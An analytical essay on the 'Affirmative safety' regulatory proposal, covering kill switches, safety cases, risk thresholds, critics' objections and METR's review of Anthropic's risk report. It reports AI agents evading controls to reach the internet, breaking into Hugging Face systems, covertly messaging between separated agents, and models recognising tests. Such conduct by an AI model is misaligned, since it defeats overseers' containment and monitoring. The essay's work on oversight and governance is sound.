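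The authors were thinking of thieves trying to get in, but a security assessment now also has to treat the model itself as a possible intruder. In July 2026, during an internal test of its hacking ability, an OpenAI research model evaded the controls that were supposed to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 日本時事新聞. The model had also written files to an internal service for storing software components, using it as a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

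The paper borrows its approach to safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which assesses whether an organization makes safety an overriding priority and gives it the attention it deserves. Visiting teams of international experts observe a nuclear plant's procedures, read its documents, interview and survey its staff, and examine its past decisions. They check, among other things, whether managers are committed to safety, whether employees understand the risks and can report them, and how much the plant spends on safety. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies could be required to provide similar evidence or to score highly enough in independent assessments.

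An assessor can't answer such questions from the written frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. A company can promise that employees may raise concerns, but an assessor has to talk to the employees, as the IAEA's teams do, to find out whether anybody listens.

Finally, the authors want companies to prepare for dangers that appear suddenly. They recommend emergency plans under which a company alerts national security officials or government AI experts as well as its own leaders, so that the government can intervene. The plans should also set out how to respond, which might include "kill switches" that let a government quickly halt a dangerous experiment, or a procedure for a company to withdraw a model safely.

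OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a partial version of this. The company divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of its standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, 日本時事新聞 reports. As in affirmative safety, missing evidence can stop a project. But OpenAI sets the standard and judges whether it has met it, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the legal requirements in California and the European Union.

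OpenAI has also built a kill switch. The system, in its *Control Room*, tracks the models running across OpenAI's research computers and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails, so the models don't keep running unsupervised.

OpenAI had been much slower on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Its monitoring system now alerts security staff and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. When a person has to decide whether to stop a job, that person works for OpenAI, but Wasil and colleagues also wanted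 the government to be able to act.

### From the evidence to a probability

A regulator who received all this evidence would still have to decide whether the risk was below the limit. Wasil and colleagues give no method for combining test scores, detector results, proofs and staff interviews into one probability. This is hard because different kinds of evidence can fail for the same reason. Suppose a behavioral test and an interpretability tool each miss 1 deceptive model in 10. They would both miss 1 in 100 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 10 if they missed the same models.

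Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, tries to combine evidence without numbers. It concludes that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to be severely and broadly misaligned in a way that the company hasn't noticed. It gives four reasons: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each of these supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent, but a model that recognizes tests could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

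In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would need to know what probability each rating stands for.

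## How the paper was received, and the objections to its central idea

"Affirmative safety" attracted little published discussion. Its clearest influence is on a report that one of its authors helped write. Critics have mostly objected to the broader idea that developers should have to prove safety, and several did so before the paper appeared.

### The Berkeley report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advised companies and governments on how to set these thresholds. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley published the report after a roundtable and a workshop with people from industry, government, universities and civil society.

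A passage headed "An Affirmative Safety Regime" cites the 2024 paper for the idea that developers should prove safety, instead of leaving others to find failures afterwards. Governments would decide how much harm is tolerable, and would need enough expertise to check developers' safety cases. Raman and colleagues add that developers might compete to write good safety cases because business customers want to limit their own liability. But Raman and colleagues concede that a safety case for a general-purpose model may not be straightforward, since its abilities interact and new behavior can appear in each setting where people use it.

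Murphy is an author of both documents, so the passage is not an independent endorsement. The report also cites outside opinion from a 2024 survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one. These results support outside limits and the power to stop, but they don't establish whether a company could show that it was within the limits.

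The Berkeley authors are cautious on that point and do not adopt the 2024 paper's numbers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they set a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. They would like to add likelihoods, and they offer templates for doing so. One template concerns AI that speeds up machine-learning research by "y%" and makes a loss of control "z%" more likely, but they leave the values of y and z for others to set.

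Raman and colleagues are stricter than the 2024 paper in one respect. They argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them or remove them with further training. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from a dangerously knowledgeable model below the limit, but it could not use that argument to meet one of these thresholds.

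### A ban by another name?

A reader who replied to Wasil's 2023 post on LessWrong told him that if he wanted to ban AI development, he should say so. Wasil answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban. The reader replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule enforced as written would stop all development. A looser rule, the reader argued, might have little to do with safety, because officials might demand a 6,000-page document that only companies with compliance departments could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model will never output a racial slur. The reader asked whether any existing system would pass, and Wasil did not reply.

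"Affirmative safety" partly answers this objection by requiring only evidence that risk is below a limit, but nobody can yet produce several of the kinds of evidence it describes. A developer whose model is too weak to cause a catastrophe could still pass. The rule would therefore leave most AI alone but could stop work on the most capable systems, perhaps for years. Supporters can reasonably say that this is the rule's purpose, but they should then accept that it may amount to a moratorium of unknown length on those systems.

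Another reader agreed with Wasil but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", having first taken his title as a demand for conclusive proof. The 2024 paper's wording is closer to this reader's than to Wasil's original. In practice, the reader expected a company to report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red-teaming and found no problems. This example leaves out most of what Wasil wanted. Wasil had objected to treating a model as safe because auditors searched for danger and found none, and the same search is no stronger as evidence when the company does it.

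In the only reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Wasil posts as Akash, Greg Colbourn argued instead for a stricter standard. He wrote that current models are relatively safe only because they are weaker than humans, and that superintelligent AI would need alignment with no failure modes. If a small risk remained, he thought the world should decide democratically whether to accept it, for example by a unanimous vote at the United Nations. That would give every country a veto, and it is hard to imagine any model being approved. Wasil and his co-authors had rejected a zero-risk standard by specifying risk limits above zero.

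Some of the LessWrong discussion concerned which industry to imitate. One reader feared that the comparison with the FDA would lose the movement allies, because the agency has at times kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and suggested aviation instead. Another defended the comparison. A drug regulator can cause deaths by approving drugs too slowly as well as too hastily, whereas an overcautious aviation regulator mostly makes flying more expensive. If advanced AI would bring large medical benefits, its regulator will face the FDA's dilemma, and a rule that counts all uncertainty against the developer resolves it in advance in favor of caution. Another worry was that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones build advanced AI first. A national rule applies to every company in the country, so this worry is mainly about developers abroad.

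*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, criticizes the wider idea on different grounds. It responded to proposals for licensing the most advanced models and to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. It argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. The only way to be sure that people can't misuse a model is to deny them direct access and give them a narrow service like ChatGPT instead. But the people inside the companies would still have full access, which would give them an enormous advantage over everybody else if AI becomes extremely powerful.

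This objection is right about guarantees of harmlessness, but the 2024 paper doesn't ask for one. The objection that the rule might concentrate power is harder to dismiss. A developer that releases its weights can't monitor what people do with them or take them back, so it would find a limit of 1 in 100,000 much harder to meet than a rival that keeps its model on its own servers. Raman and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might be set halfway to the level of a human expert. Wasil and colleagues list concentration of power among their eight risks, but each developer would report only on the risks from its own activities, so no report would cover the concentration that the rule itself might cause.

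Another objection is that the argument is circular, because it assumes that AI is dangerous in order to justify making developers prove that it is safe. Governments might have stifled a great deal of innovation if they had treated every earlier invention this way. Campos had addressed this objection in his 2023 piece *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. He argued that there was already plenty of evidence of danger, and that people understood a nuclear plant far better than they understood GPT-5, then unreleased. He conceded that it is hard to rule out risks when a system operates in the whole world, but saw no reason to lower the standard when billions of lives were at stake.

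Wasil and colleagues also cite infant cribs, for which US regulators often require affirmative evidence of safety. Governments therefore don reserve this burden of proof for technologies that might end civilization. But a crib maker can pay a modest sum for a test that settles whether a crib is safe. The burden is light where good tests exist, and the dispute over AI is largely about what to do until they exist for AI.

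### Estimating very small probabilities

Someone who accepts the burden in principle may still doubt that a developer could ever show a risk to be below 1 in 100,000. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI were "too nascent" for good quantitative analysis. A year later, Raman and colleagues similarly wrote that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may suggest a very broad range instead of a clear line.

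Testing alone won't show that failures are rare enough, because it would take too many trials. If each trial independently has probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs enough clean trials that a model with exactly that failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes about 300,000 trials, or about 474,000 if one of them fails. A thousand clean trials, which is a respectable test by current standards, would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330.

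The trials must also represent real use, which is difficult to arrange when attackers choose the inputs and models can recognize tests. The limits in the 2024 paper apply to catastrophes, and a company can't measure how often those would occur by running 300,000 conversations. It would have to release the model into 300,000 separate worlds and count how many suffered a catastrophe, which is impossible.

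An engineer would instead break the catastrophe into steps. According to Raman and colleagues, the FDA does something similar for medical devices, combining the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. For an AI model, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to use it for a biological attack, a 1 in 100 chance that it then gives them decisive help, and a 1 in 100 chance that they succeed with that help. The combined risk is 1 in 100,000. Each step is common enough to study, at least in principle. But if each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 3,700.

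SaferAI, the organization that Campos represented, has since built nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These models are a real advance on having no estimates, but cyberattacks suit this kind of modeling because they happen constantly and leave records that analysts can use as a baseline. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe.

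The best case for stating probabilities anyway is that companies judge how much risk to accept even when they don't state them. A company that promises extra safeguards when its model reaches a certain ability has already accepted some risk below that point, without saying how much. Raman and colleagues make this argument, citing earlier work by Campos. They also report that Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk, since a model's abilities are only a proxy for the harm people care about. Koessler and colleagues knew how unreliable the estimates were. They advised using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on capability thresholds for the time being.

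They also pointed out that a limit should be stricter if the analysis behind it covers only a few of the ways harm could occur, or only a short period. The 2024 paper doesn't specify which scenarios or what period the analysis should cover.

A regulator would also have to decide how to treat disagreement among experts. If four of five experts put a model's risk at 1 in a million and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in a million, which is within a limit of 1 in 100,000. But the average is about 1 in 5,000, or 20 times the limit, and the highest estimate is 100 times the limit. Raman and colleagues face a similar choice when they discuss uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker. They would let a developer compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold, but say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to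 more testing. The 2024 principle seems to require the upper end, because otherwise the developer benefits from the uncertainty. Hardly any frontier model would then pass, because estimates for rare catastrophes are so wide.

The numbers can help expose a disagreement or show which step in a chain matters most, but they can't yet be used to establish that a frontier model's risk is below 1 in 100,000. Raman and colleagues also warn that people who rely only on probabilistic methods may concentrate on the dangers that are easiest to quantify. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, set conservatively, which is probably as much as a regulator could enforce today.

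### Safety case or paperwork

The reader who imagined a 6,000-page proof was worried about the cost, but also that a company could write a long, orderly document without learning anything from it, particularly if the people writing it knew what conclusion their employer needed.

In 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argued that developers have to make the case for safety throughout development. They were criticizing other papers on AI safety cases, but their point partly applies to "Affirmative safety" too. Wasil and colleagues want companies to show safety before development as well as before deployment, and they suggest that safe-by-design principles could apply at every stage. Most of their concrete tests, however, examine a model that has already been trained. By then the company has paid for the training, and an unfavorable finding is much more expensive to act on. Since Wasil and colleagues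 don't specify when the evidence is due, a regulator could follow their proposal exactly and still receive every safety case in the week before launch.

Barrett and colleagues raised a related concern in August 2026, that safety documents can go beyond what developers understand about their systems. "Affirmative safety" answers this concern better, because it treats poor understanding as a source of risk in itself. It cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that catastrophic failures often come from complexity and from tightly coupled parts, where trouble in one spreads quickly to the next. A developer that could not predict its model's behavior in new situations would do badly under the proposal, however well it wrote. This protection depends on a regulator with enough staff and the willingness to mark down an impressive document.

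A standard can also do harm by being too specific. One of the replies to Wasil in 2023 quoted Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who suspected that checking a model for deception might be harder than preventing it, because the checker faces a capable adversary trying to escape detection. If regulators settled on behavioral tests by outside auditors, for example, passing those tests could come to be treated as proof of safety, and companies would then have little reason to work on preventing deception. Wasil agreed that the training process mattered and said that regulators should be flexible about what evidence they accept. The 2024 paper allows that flexibility by including a separate category for developmental evidence, but this also gives companies more freedom to choose evidence that makes them look good.

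These worries came closest to a real test in October 2026, when METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, grew out of ARC Evals, the team that prompted Wasil's 2023 post. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

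In the terms of the March 2024 safety-case report, the evidence mainly supported an inability argument, which will weaken as Anthropic's models improve. A regulator applying affirmative safety could perhaps have accepted the conclusion for the models of July 2026, if it was willing to accept "low" instead of a number, but it would have had no good reason to extend that approval to their successors. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have missed this, because "low" doesn't show which kind of argument supports it.

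The review also bears on how much a regulator would need to see. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was therefore more than paperwork. METR could publish its view, but it had no authority to make Anthropic act on it.
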